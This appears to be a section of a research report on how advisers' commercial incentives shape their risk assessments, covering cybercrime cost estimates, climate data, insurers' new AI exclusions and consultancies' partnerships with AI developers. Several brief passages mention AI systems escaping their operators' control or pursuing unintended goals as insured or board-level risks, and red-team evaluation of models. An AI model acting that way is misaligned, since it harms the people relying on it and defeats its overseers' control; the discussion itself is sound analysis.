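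In 2011 Detica, part of the defence company BAE, estimated for the British government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. Espionage and stolen business secrets made up about 60% of this, and outsiders could not verify many of the calculations, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011).

Headline figures have since grown much larger. Cybersecurity Ventures (2026), the publisher of *Cybercrime Magazine*, puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $10.5 trillion for 2025, or about a tenth of world output. Lukosiute and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, estimate about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their estimate leaves out indirect costs such as lost business and stolen designs, but those would have to be about 20 times the costs it includes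 to account for the difference.

The lower estimate also depends heavily on judgement. The British survey recorded only the cost of each company's worst attack, and Lukosiute and colleagues tripled it to allow for the others. Counting the worst attack alone would cut their estimate for businesses from about $200 billion to $60 billion. The extreme assumption that all of the roughly 20 attacks a year were equally costly would raise it to about $1.2 trillion, which would still leave the total far below $10.5 trillion.

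Some very large estimates of cyber losses come from researchers with no security products to sell. One of RAND's models produced a figure of $22.5 trillion, which Lukosiute and colleagues regard as a theoretical maximum that companies could lose, not what they lose in a year. An adviser who quotes it as an annual cost exaggerates the risk.

These inflated totals appeared while insurers were neglecting silent cyber cover, so the advice a company received could overstate the average cyber loss and understate the worst one.

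### Extreme scenarios and property scores in climate data

One complaint about companies that sell climate-risk data is that they rely on RCP8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions keep rising throughout the century. Many researchers now consider this scenario unlikely. A bank can reasonably use it to test whether it would survive extreme conditions, but a seller who presents the result as the expected outcome overstates the risk. The choice of scenario matters much more for losses in 2090 than for a mortgage that ends in 2045, because temperatures in different scenarios take decades to diverge.

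The other complaint is that risk scores for individual properties are unreliable. A house's chance of flooding can depend on the height of its doorstep or the state of a nearby drain, which a national model may not include. Unreliable scores can be too low as well as too high. Owners complain about high scores, which may put off buyers, but have no reason to complain about low ones, so complaints are poor evidence of whether scores are too high or too low on average.

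MSCI's updated climate model is a clearer example of a figure that was probably too high, since it used a damage estimate that *Nature* later retracted. But the error began in the academic paper, so MSCI's wish to sell data does not explain it.

### What a warning earned each adviser

A rival hypothesis, that advisers lean towards the answer that sells their service, could explain both kinds of error. They would tend to understate a risk when a warning would stop a transaction that pays them, and overstate it when they sell the remedy. The table groups the cases by how a warning would have affected the adviser's income.

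| Adviser and risk | Effect of a warning on income | Predicted lean | What the adviser did | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies, structured debt | Could lose the fee | Low | Understated | Yes |
| Rating agencies, private credit | Could lose the fee | Low | Understated, by a disputed amount | Yes |
| Stifel and Grange, CDOs | Could lose the sale | Low | Understated | Yes |
| KPMG, New Century | Could lose the client | Low | Understated, according to the examiner | Yes |
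| Ernst & Young, Lehman | Could lose the client | Low | Withheld a warning from directors | Yes |
| PwC, AIG | Could lose the client | Low | Warned seven months before the rescue | No |
| Pollution auditors, Gujarat | Could lose the client | Low | Understated at dirty plants, overstated at very clean ones | Partly |
| Auditors, climate change in accounts | Could annoy the client | Low | Disclosed little, accuracy unknown | Unclear |
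| Auditors, year 2000 | Could annoy the client or sell repairs | Either | Demanded certified systems | Unclear |
| Brokers, silent cyber cover | Could sell a cyber policy or provoke an exclusion | Either | Warned in public, private advice unknown | Unclear |
| Marsh, contingent commissions | Could raise premiums or reduce insurers' profits | Either | No evidence about the size of risks | Unclear |
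| IDC, year 2000 | Could sell research either way | Either | Reassured clients, by its own account | Unclear |
| Life insurance agents, India | Could sell more insurance | High | Agreed with what customers believed | Partly |
| Mercer, climate damage | Could sell more advice | High | Gave falsely precise and possibly low losses | No |
| Aon, climate damage | Could sell more advice | High | Gave large losses that a critic thought too low | Unclear |
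| MSCI, climate damage | Could sell more data | High | Probably too low, then probably too high | No |
| Consultants and suppliers, year 2000 | Could sell repairs | High | Overstated, by an unknown amount | Yes |
| Security companies, cybercrime | Could sell protection | High | Overstated | Yes |

The hypothesis works best when a warning would clearly end a sale or create one. It fails badly on Mercer's modest loss estimates. Its defenders could say that reassurance sold better to trustees, but they could also have explained an alarming report as a way to sell more advice.

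To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to record what the adviser would earn from each possible answer before they see the advice. This is difficult when a firm sells several services, as with consultancies that sell AI and advise on its risks.

PwC's warning to AIG contradicts the prediction in the other direction. The firm may have feared a lawsuit more than losing the client, and the audit partners may also have been conscientious. The Gujarat auditors' false readings at very clean plants do not fit the prediction either, since they probably resulted from low fees rather than the client's wishes.

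### Why famous cases are a poor sample

The table cannot show how often advisers understate or overstate risks, because most of its cases are famous. Suppose advisers assess 100 new risks, understating 50 and overstating 50. Disasters follow in eight of the understated cases but only two of the overstated ones, partly because worried clients took precautions. A study of only the ten disasters would find that advisers understated the risk in 80% of cases, even though they overstated risks just as often across all 100.

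Risks that advisers correctly dismissed are the hardest to find, because no court or inquiry examines them. IDC says that two years before the year 2000 date change it was advising clients not to expect a catastrophe. It had a reason to publicise this advice after the date passed quietly, and would have had a reason not to mention it if it had been wrong.

A fair test would need a list of risks drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could, for example, take every new risk that insurers and regulators named in 2010 and collect what advisers told their clients about each one. Judges who did not know the outcomes would then compare the advice with the evidence available at the time.

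If 70% of advisers' errors understated the risk, a study of about 50 independent cases would have an 80% chance of detecting that tendency at the usual 5% significance level. Getting the advice would be harder, because most of it is private. A regulator such as the FCA, which has already examined London brokers' private agreements, could get it more easily than a university.

Some studies come close to this for one kind of advice. Research on going-concern warnings counts false alarms as well as missed failures, and the studies of private credit ratings include bonds that never defaulted. But auditors and rating agencies have long records of ordinary bankruptcies and defaults, so these results may not apply to risks without such records. Lukosiute and colleagues collected 27 estimates of cybercrime costs without choosing them by outcome, but they calculated 20 of these themselves from other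 organisations' data, so those 20 are not advice given to clients.

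## Insurance brokers and unstated AI cover

Erin Kenneally, whose company helps insurers price AI risk, told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*) that most companies have not bought insurance written for AI. When an AI system causes harm, they have to claim on general liability, professional, cyber or directors' policies, many of which do not mention AI. The industry calls such unstated cover "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that led to most of the insured losses from NotPetya. In 2026 American insurers began adding AI exclusions, so a broker's advice that a client is covered can become wrong at the next renewal.

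### One AI agent and four policies

Suppose an American software company runs an AI agent that answers clients' tax questions and changes their computer systems. The agent misreads a new rule and gives 400 clients the same wrong advice, which costs each of them $25,000 in penalties. It also deletes a food wholesaler's order records and switches off the cooling in its warehouse, which ruins the stock. The software company's shareholders then sue its directors for poor oversight.

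The table applies a list of policy types and their gaps from *Insuring the AI age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025), published by the broker WTW (formerly Willis Towers Watson).

| Loss | Policy most likely to pay | Possible obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' penalties, $10 million | Professional (technology errors and omissions) | Clients may have to show clear negligence, and cover is uncertain if no human checked the advice |
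| Wholesaler's deleted records | Professional | The same |
| Wholesaler's ruined stock | General liability | A cyber exclusion or a new AI exclusion |
| Shareholders' lawsuit | Directors' and officers' | An exclusion for fraud or AI |

General liability insurance covers injury, damage to property and certain other wrongs such as defamation. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not pay the $10 million even without an AI exclusion. A cyber policy might not help either, because it usually requires a security breach and nobody broke in. WTW (2025) warned in March of that year that this requirement might rule out losses from an AI model that fails to work as intended.

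The software company could also run out of cover. If its professional policy has a limit of $5 million, it would have to pay the other half of the $10 million in penalties itself. It would probably recover little from the firm that supplied the AI model. *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If the company pays $200,000 a year for the model, it could recover at most 2% of the penalties.

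### The standard exclusion forms

Most American general liability policies build on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 ISO has offered insurers three optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI.

| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
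| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

In the example, CG 40 47 would remove the cover for the ruined stock. None of the forms would affect the claims for wrong tax advice, which fall under the professional policy. For those claims, the insurer W. R. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary policies matters more. It applies to almost any use or development of AI. It applies even when a client fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

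ISO's forms are narrower, but their limits are unclear. CG 40 48 (ISO, *Exclusion*, 2025) defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data and able to "create content or responses". CG 35 08 uses the same definition. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated camera system that lets thousands of defective products through factory inspection. Few people would call that generative AI, but an insurer could argue that each "pass" is a response under this definition.

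The words "arising out of" may also exclude claims in which AI played only a small part. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance to builders, reads them to mean that a builder who used AI for only one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to the damage. Courts may not accept that reading. They read exclusions narrowly in the NotPetya case, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case had yet tested the AI exclusions.

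### Which insurers exclude AI and which cover it

Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed ISO's forms or their own versions with state regulators by April 2026, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity also have their own exclusions, according to the Intelligence Council.

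Trades Coverage searched the filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. Every state except Minnesota had at least one, and 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain it, and one insurer can create dozens of records by filing in many states. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an American association of insurance agents, quotes an early prediction by a co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. *Most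 carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers were still silent on AI in September 2026.

More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent cover, according to a report cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. This figure must be rough, because surveys mentioned in InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* found that many insurers do not track AI at all.

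Some insurers sell affirmative cover for AI. The Royal Gazette lists separate policies from Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo, and reports that Axa XL, Hiscox and Beazley are clarifying what they cover through amendments and industry-specific products. A broker interviewed in *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* (Davis) says many cyber insurers have confirmed that they still intend to cover losses involving AI.

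A company that loses its old cover may not qualify for the new kind. Testudo's policy covers clients' financial losses from AI errors, as well as injury, property damage and defamation. But before its launch, Testudo planned to turn away companies that sell AI products or adapt another firm's model to make their own. That would probably rule out the software company in the example. Trades Coverage found no separate AI policy for builders from any insurer in the admitted market, where state regulators oversee policy wording.

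### What brokers have told clients

Lior interviewed underwriters, brokers and companies that use AI, and found that brokers tended to reassure clients that their existing policies were enough unless there was an obvious gap. This is the most direct evidence that brokers may have understated an AI risk. The finding comes from a page published by a broker, which had little reason to make the profession look complacent.

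The reassurance may have been right when brokers gave it. Before 2026 few policies excluded AI, and many would have paid for at least some AI losses. But Lior and Madhok found gaps in nearly every type of policy they examined, so a broker who said only that the client was covered left out part of the risk. The interviews do not show how many brokers did this. Brokers earn commission on new policies, which gives them a reason to mention gaps, so their pay does not obviously explain the omission. However, a broker with no AI policy to sell would gain little from worrying a client.

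Since then, brokers have issued many public warnings. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* tells builders to check whether CG 40 47 is in their policy and gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer might refuse to pay even if an engineer had approved the drawing. Gallagher also warns that public bodies often require builders to have standard liability insurance, so a builder whose policy now excludes AI may be breaking its contract without knowing it. In October 2026, brokers were urging businesses generally to check their cover, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026).

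The quality of private advice probably varies more than these warnings suggest. Jennifer Wilson, a senior cyber broker at WTW, says in Snape's *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage* that AI expertise is uneven among both the retail brokers who deal with clients and the wholesale brokers who give them specialist help. Some wholesalers negotiate broader wording, while others think the usual definition of technology services is enough. Some believe a client needs AI wording in its cyber policy but not in its professional policy, which Wilson calls inaccurate. In the example, that mistake could leave the software company without cover for its largest loss.

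Wilson works for a broker that sells this expertise, so she has some interest in calling it scarce. But she admits that her own team relies on silent cover in cyber and technology policies and has to negotiate better wording with insurers one at a time.

Commercial interests are more obvious in some of the research. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re wrote *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* (Hill and Pocock) with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo. The broker Lockton Re wrote a report on gaps in AI cover with Armilla. Testudo and Armilla both sell the cover described as missing in the reports. Anyone can check the exclusions in the published forms, but claims about how much companies stand to lose deserve more caution.

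### How far silent cyber is a guide

| | Silent cyber | Silent AI |
|---|---|---|
| New exclusions | Lloyd's required clear wording from 2020, after NotPetya | Standard American forms from January 2026, while a major AI loss was still hypothetical |
| Brokers' warnings | Marsh warned in 2015, two years before NotPetya | WTW warned in March 2025, before ISO's forms were available |
| Common rule | Lloyd's insurers had to cover or exclude cyber losses | Exclusions are optional |
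| Replacement cover | Separate cyber policies existed, with little cover for physical damage | A few specialist policies, with gaps for builders and AI developers |
| Loss data | Little | Little |
| Shared cause | Widely used software | Widely used AI models |

Insurers have acted sooner this time, probably because they remember NotPetya. Brokers also warned before a disaster, but Marsh had done the same in 2015, before NotPetya. The brokers' warnings look better timed now mainly because insurers introduced exclusions sooner. Without a rule like the one at Lloyd's, a client may find that one of its policies excludes AI, another covers it and a third does not mention it.

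Better loss data may be slow to arrive. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, says that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurers also need to know how often models fail, but developers mostly publish benchmark scores, which measure how well a model performs set tasks. Models change quickly too, so claims from one year may be of little use in predicting the next year's.

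A fault in one model could cause correlated losses in businesses that have nothing else in common. If a law firm, a hospital and a builder all use it, the firm could claim on its professional policy, the hospital on its malpractice policy and the builder on its liability policy in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb one company's AI failure but not thousands of claims caused by a flaw in a widely used model, according to The Intelligence Council.

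Using several models may not solve the problem. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re says that developers may make their models more alike by tuning them to the same benchmarks (Rosanes 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). The same article cites a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider that cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, which shows how much damage one shared supplier can do. Unlike an outage, bad advice from an AI model could go unnoticed for months, but companies that use the model differently or check its answers would not all suffer the same loss.

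### What clients can infer from an exclusion

An exclusion shows that an insurer will not cover a risk for the premium it is charging, but not that the risk is large. Suppose an insurer thinks that AI will add between $1 and $100 a year to the cost of a $1,000 policy. It may exclude AI because it cannot choose a price, even if the true cost turns out to be $2. An insurer may also exclude a risk because it thinks the loss belongs in another policy, or because it wants to charge extra to cover it.

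An exclusion reveals little about how dangerous an insurer thinks a risk is. Chubb, for example, has filed AI exclusions in the United States, yet its leaflet for brokers, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, states that AI is "not creating a new category of insured risk". In Chubb's view, AI makes existing kinds of loss faster, larger and harder to trace. A broker who presents an exclusion as proof of great danger therefore overstates what the insurer knows. It is also a mistake to treat a policy that doesn't mention AI as proof of safety.

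Lawsuits give some idea of the ordinary risk. Generative AI cases in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Gallagher Re figures in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The Intelligence Council puts the total since 2020 at just over 700 and the growth in the last year at 137%. If these rates refer to new cases each year and the number rose steadily, there were only about 25 to 40 new cases in 2021 and 300 to 400 in 2025. Patent and copyright claims were the two largest categories. The growth is real, but these cases provide almost no evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

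### Ordinary errors and advanced AI

Wrong tax advice and deleted records are ordinary errors, even when an AI agent repeats them hundreds of times. Advanced AI risk involves much more severe harm, such as criminals using a powerful model to sabotage a chemical plant, or an AI system causing deaths after its operators lose control of it. ISO's forms exclude a technology and do not mention misuse or loss of control, so CG 40 47 could remove cover for both a chatbot's libel and deaths at the chemical plant.

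The plant's owner could lose cover even if it used no AI, because the form does not limit the exclusion to harm caused by the owner's own AI. Berkley's exclusion expressly applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". A policy without an AI exclusion might pay, unless another exclusion applied, such as one for war. Companies that ask their brokers only about their own chatbots could easily miss the risk from other people's AI.

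The most capable models are the hardest for insurers to assess. Gallagher Re cites Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially released only to vetted partners. Pocock argues that nobody can meaningfully price a model that independent experts cannot test, and that insurers may charge extra for the uncertainty. Restricting a dangerous model may still be sensible, since wider access could make misuse more likely.

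Lior and Madhok mention a possible government scheme to share the cost of a catastrophic AI loss, like those many countries have for terrorism. Even with such a scheme, insurance prices would be a poor measure of advanced AI risk, because an insurer's losses stop at its policy limits. An insurer with 1,000 policies of $5 million each would pay at most $5 billion in claims, whether a disaster costs society $10 billion or $1 trillion.

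## Consultancies that sell AI and advise on its risks

Even if an insurer refuses to cover a company's AI, the board still has to decide whether to use it. Many boards ask a consultancy or one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which also do a lot of consulting. Deloitte (2026) says its clients include nearly 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. These firms also earn money by installing AI systems, often in partnership with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A frank warning about AI could therefore lose them work, but it could also help them sell services that make AI safer.

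### Revenue from advice and installation

The research group Source Global estimates that clients will spend $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026, 8% more than in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). About $140 billion of this is for advice on new technology, including AI, and $236 billion is for implementation, the work of getting systems running. Neither figure is for AI alone. But because clients spend more on implementation than on advice about new technology, a consultancy that does both has a lot to lose by advising a client to wait.

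Consulting brings in almost half of the global revenue of EY, KPMG and PwC, and nearly two thirds of Deloitte's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026). All four are expanding their managed services, in which they run part of a client's business, such as its money-laundering checks, under a multi-year contract. AI agents let them do this with fewer people and higher profit margins. PwC wants managed services to produce 20% to 25% of its global advisory revenue, and KPMG wants them to produce 15% to 20% of its American consulting fees.

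A firm that uses its own AI agents to run a client's money-laundering checks would be criticising its own product if it warned about the agents. But the contract also gives the firm a reason to be careful, because it could hardly blame anyone else if they missed a criminal.

Some of the firms' older work is shrinking. The Italian bank UniCredit cut its spending on external consultants by 24% in the first half of 2026. Source Global found that 55% of clients planned to use the Big Four more over the next 12 months, down from 80% a year earlier. AI sales matter more to a firm whose older work is shrinking. The strategy consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) calls AI a "significant and fast-growing share of our work".

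Clients have some power to change these incentives. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb has pressed its advisers to accept fixed prices or fees that depend on performance, partly because consulting partners typically earn more by selling more to the same client each year. Performance fees would penalise a firm for installing a system that soon fails, but would do little about a rare disaster, which would probably happen after the client had made its last payment.

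### Partnerships with AI developers

In February 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini to install its platform for AI agents in their clients' businesses. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said it chose consultancies because they already had deep relationships with the companies it needed to reach, TechInformed reports. BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, said companies had to adopt AI "at scale", according to Fortune (2026).

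The consultancies McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini then invested in OpenAI's own installation business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, which launched in May with more than $4 billion from investors (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI owns the majority. Investors are guaranteed a minimum return of 17.5%, and their profits are capped, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026).

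If the consultancies have the same terms as the other investors, their stakes resemble loans more than shares. They would gain little extra if AI sold very well, and would lose money only if the guarantee failed. The stakes therefore give them a fairly weak reason to talk up AI. The work that comes with the stakes gives them a stronger reason. Bain & Company (2026) says its private equity clients, which buy and sell whole companies, have priority access to its joint projects with the new business.

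PwC and KPMG announced large agreements with Anthropic in the same month. PwC will train and certify 30,000 American staff on Anthropic's model, Claude, and has set up a business unit that uses Claude to reorganise clients' finance departments, according to Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026). PwC also helps run Anthropic's finance office, so Anthropic is both its client and its supplier. KPMG (2026) is building Claude into Digital Gateway, the platform its staff use for client work, and has given all of its more than 276,000 staff access to Claude.

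The table shows what each firm could lose or gain by warning a client frankly about AI. The last two columns are inferences from what the firms sell.

| Firm | Tie to AI | What a warning could cost | What it could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, Capgemini | OpenAI alliance and a stake in its Deployment Company | Installation work | Advice on which AI projects to drop |
| Bain | A stake in the same company, and a partnership with Anthropic | Joint work for private equity clients | The same |
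| BCG | OpenAI alliance | Installation work | The same |
| Accenture | Installs OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and evaluates Anthropic's models | Installation work and Anthropic's payments for the evaluation | A name for strict evaluation |
| PwC | Business unit built on Claude, with Anthropic as a client | The unit's sales and Anthropic's fees | AI assurance fees |
| KPMG | Claude inside its main client platform | Use of the platform | AI assurance fees |
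| EY | Runs clients' finance, risk and tax work | Long contracts | AI assurance fees |
| Deloitte | Builds controls into technology companies' AI products | Installation work | Fees for AI controls and assurance |

Several of these firms work with more than one developer. PwC opened a centre for Google's Gemini models three weeks before its Anthropic announcement (PwC, 2026). Bain joined the top tier of Anthropic's partners in August, three months after investing in OpenAI's business (Anthropic, *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network*, 2026). KPMG also works with Microsoft and Google, according to its executives in *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A firm with several partners can criticise one developer without losing much business, because it can move the client to another developer's model. It would still lose the sale if it told the client not to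 use AI agents at all.

The developers may also become competitors. In March a Capgemini executive estimated that OpenAI had about 70 engineers who could work on site with clients. Two months later OpenAI agreed to buy the consultancy Tomoro, which would add about 150 engineers and specialists. A consultancy that fears losing clients to OpenAI has a commercial reason to warn them about depending on one supplier, though the warning could still be correct.

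### Warnings that sell assurance

Assurance is an independent opinion that a statement or system meets a stated standard. A firm that sells assurance can profit from warning clients about AI's risks, as long as they still go ahead with AI.

Suppose a consultancy could earn $5 million by installing AI agents and another $1 million by designing and testing controls for them. If it says the risk is small, the client has an 80% chance of going ahead without the controls, so the consultancy's expected revenue is $4 million. If it warns of serious risks and recommends the controls, the chance falls to 75%, but the client would buy both services, so expected revenue rises to $4.5 million. If it advises waiting a year, and the client then has only a 20% chance of buying both services, expected revenue is $1.2 million. Warning of the risks and recommending controls therefore earns the most on average,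 unless it reduces the chance of the client going ahead to below about 67%.

These numbers are invented, but the ranking fits the hypothesis that advisers lean towards the answer that sells their service. If that hypothesis is right, consultancies will discuss a danger more readily when a client can pay to reduce it than when the only good response is to wait.

Deloitte's August 2026 announcement of expanded AI assurance services fits this prediction. Deloitte warned that 74% of companies planned to use AI agents within two years but only 21% had mature arrangements for governing them, a gap it said put companies at "significant risk". The two figures are not directly comparable, since a company that plans to use agents within two years may still have time to prepare. Frank Milano, who leads Deloitte's American assurance business, promised governance that "enables innovation instead of blocking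 it". That may be what most clients need, but it leaves little room to conclude that a particular system should not go ahead.

All of the Big Four accounting firms were developing AI assurance by June 2025, according to *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025). PwC was already checking some clients' chatbots for accuracy and bias. Hundreds of British firms offered some form of AI assurance, but AI developers often provided it. The Big Four are more independent than a developer checking its own product, and have long experience of working to detailed standards. But they also have partnerships with developers, so clients still have a reason to ask who else is paying them.

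A more direct conflict arises when a developer pays for an evaluation of its own models. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture to provide evaluators who will work inside Anthropic. They come from Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture owns. They will red-team the models (attack them to find weaknesses), test safeguards and check whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

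Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, much as a bond issuer pays a rating agency. Accenture also has the largest group of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic). A damning evaluation could therefore hurt both Accenture's sales of Claude and its relationship with Anthropic.

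Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be a better way to pay evaluators, but says neither exists yet. It also says there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Faculty's staff can watch training and question employees instead of relying on what Anthropic publishes. This access is an advantage, but it doesn't make them less dependent on Anthropic. Experiments on disclosure give little reason to think that admitting a conflict of interest removes the bias.

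### What KPMG and EY tell boards

In the first half of 2026, KPMG and EY each published a guide to AI for boards in any industry. The guides are easy to compare because they share an audience and both firms audit companies as well as advising them. They are a convenience sample, and two guides are too few to represent the Big Four, let alone strategy consultancies such as McKinsey and BCG.

KPMG wrote its guide, *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026), with INSEAD, a French business school. EY's guide is a shorter memorandum by Henderson and Smith (2026), in *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*.

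| Topic | KPMG and INSEAD | EY (Henderson and Smith) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Indirectly, by asking that data be "legally obtained" | Indirectly, as part of legal risk |
| Cyber attack | Yes | No |
| Severe misuse | Partly, by listing "bad actors" and sabotage | No |
| Loss of control | Yes, as "agentic AI misalignment" | Partly, by recommending tests for "unintended behaviors" |
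| Dependence on one supplier | Yes | No |
| Slower adoption | Lets boards review the case for moving "more cautiously" | No, but recommends testing before problems spread |

KPMG's guide is evidence against the idea that firms simply hide the risks of what they sell. Although it appeared five weeks before the Anthropic agreement, it advises boards to plan for an AI supplier failing or its services being banned by law. It also names misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what its users or developers intended. However, the term appears in a list with misinformation, data poisoning and privacy breaches, and the list doesn't show how likely misalignment is or how much damage it could do.

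Both guides warn about moving too slowly. KPMG and INSEAD tell boards to guard against competitors taking their market share, and an article in Fortune (2026) promoting their guide told executives they would have to adapt "or die". Henderson and Smith advise boards to "account for the risk of not moving boldly enough". According to CIO Dive, EY thinks this risk may now be as significant as traditional technology risks.

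A consultancy can warn about delay without understating the dangers of AI. A company can lose customers by adopting a useful technology too late, and its board should weigh that possible loss against the other risks. To do so, the board needs a realistic estimate of the benefits, and EY's figures are not a good basis for one. Henderson and Smith rely on the experience of EY's own leaders when they write that redesigning processes around AI can improve efficiency by more than 90%. They also report that 71% of senior leaders at organisations investing at least $10 million in AI saw "significant" productivity gains from it, but few executives want to call such an investment a failure.

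Other sources are less enthusiastic. In Source Global's survey, only one in three clients said that an IT transformation overseen by external advisers had been wholly successful. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025) write in *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide from the American directors' association NACD, that companies do not know whether, how or when AI will deliver a return. Like the consultancies, they mention competitive threats. EY's guide may mislead boards more by exaggerating the rewards than by playing down any particular risk.

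In another guide, EY describes the absence of mandatory federal AI rules in the United States as a "strategic opportunity" because companies can design governance to suit themselves. That is true for a company that would have governed its AI well anyway, but one that would have done only the minimum required may do less without rules.

A firm's advice can change within months. In November 2026 EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), a briefing on an American agreement about superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. A guide from February is therefore weak evidence of what EY's clients heard by the end of the year.

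### Whether the omissions are reasonable

Most companies use AI that someone else developed. A retailer with a customer-service chatbot is much more likely to be harmed by wrong answers than by a model escaping its developer's control, which the retailer can do almost nothing to prevent. Directors also have limited time. Henderson and Smith can therefore defend spending most of their short memorandum on errors, jobs and accountability.

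This defence is weaker for the other gaps in EY's guide. The retailer can find out what would happen if its AI supplier shut down, or if a hacker took over an agent with access to customers' accounts, and prepare for both. These are ordinary business risks, and advice on them would be useful to almost every reader. But EY sells cybersecurity services and has studied which board committees oversee cybersecurity, so its clients may well hear about cyber attacks from another part of the firm. The guide is an incomplete list of AI risks, but that doesn't show that EY keeps quiet about them.

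Fees also seem unlikely to explain these particular gaps. EY could sell a client help with cybersecurity or a plan for losing a supplier, and its guide recommends "third-party assessments" of AI systems, which the Big Four provide. If EY had wanted to use the guide to sell as many services as possible, we would expect a longer list of dangers. The memorandum's focus on strategy probably explains more of the gaps than fees do.

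### What the advisers know about AI

Advice may also be weak because the advisers know too little. To write their guide, KPMG and INSEAD consulted more than 25 board members, along with investors, governance experts and AI specialists. EY relied on its own leaders' experience with clients, conversations with directors and 19 investors, and the risks that large companies had disclosed. These methods are good for learning what worries directors but poor for learning about dangers that directors have not heard of, so a guide based on them may repeat much of what boards have already told the firm.

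AI developers publish safety reports that describe tests of their models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. These reports would be a better source on misuse and loss of control, although the developers are reporting on their own products. EY's description of its method does not mention them.

Directors are badly placed to notice what is missing. In a survey by KPMG (2026), nearly three quarters of boards appeared to have only moderate or limited expertise in AI. Henderson and Smith found that only 12% of the 100 largest American companies disclosed any AI training for their board between January and November 2025, though some of the others may have trained their directors without disclosing it.

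The firms are training their own staff on a very large scale, but mostly to use AI. Anthropic certifies its partners' staff and records the level each person has reached. A consultant can learn how to build a reliable agent from such a course, but it is a less obvious place to learn when a client should not use one, because Anthropic wants the client to buy Claude.

The amount of training is also a poor guide to skill. KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin analysed 1.4 million interactions between KPMG's staff and AI. Rema Serafi, who leads KPMG's American tax practice, told Lichtenberg that only 5% of the interactions produced "meaningful outcomes". Serafi found this encouraging because it left room to improve. The study measured how staff used AI, not the quality of their advice, but it suggests that access to a powerful model does not quickly make a tax adviser an AI expert.

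Oliver Dörler, the head of AI at the German bank Commerzbank, says the bank often found that consultants "learn more from us than we learn from them". Commerzbank also plans to spend less on consultants, so his remark is not neutral. Expertise also varies a great deal within and between firms. Accenture's Faculty can red-team the most capable models, so its expertise is much closer to what a board would need to understand severe misuse or loss of control. Accenture's clients would benefit only if Faculty's findings reached the consultants who advise them.

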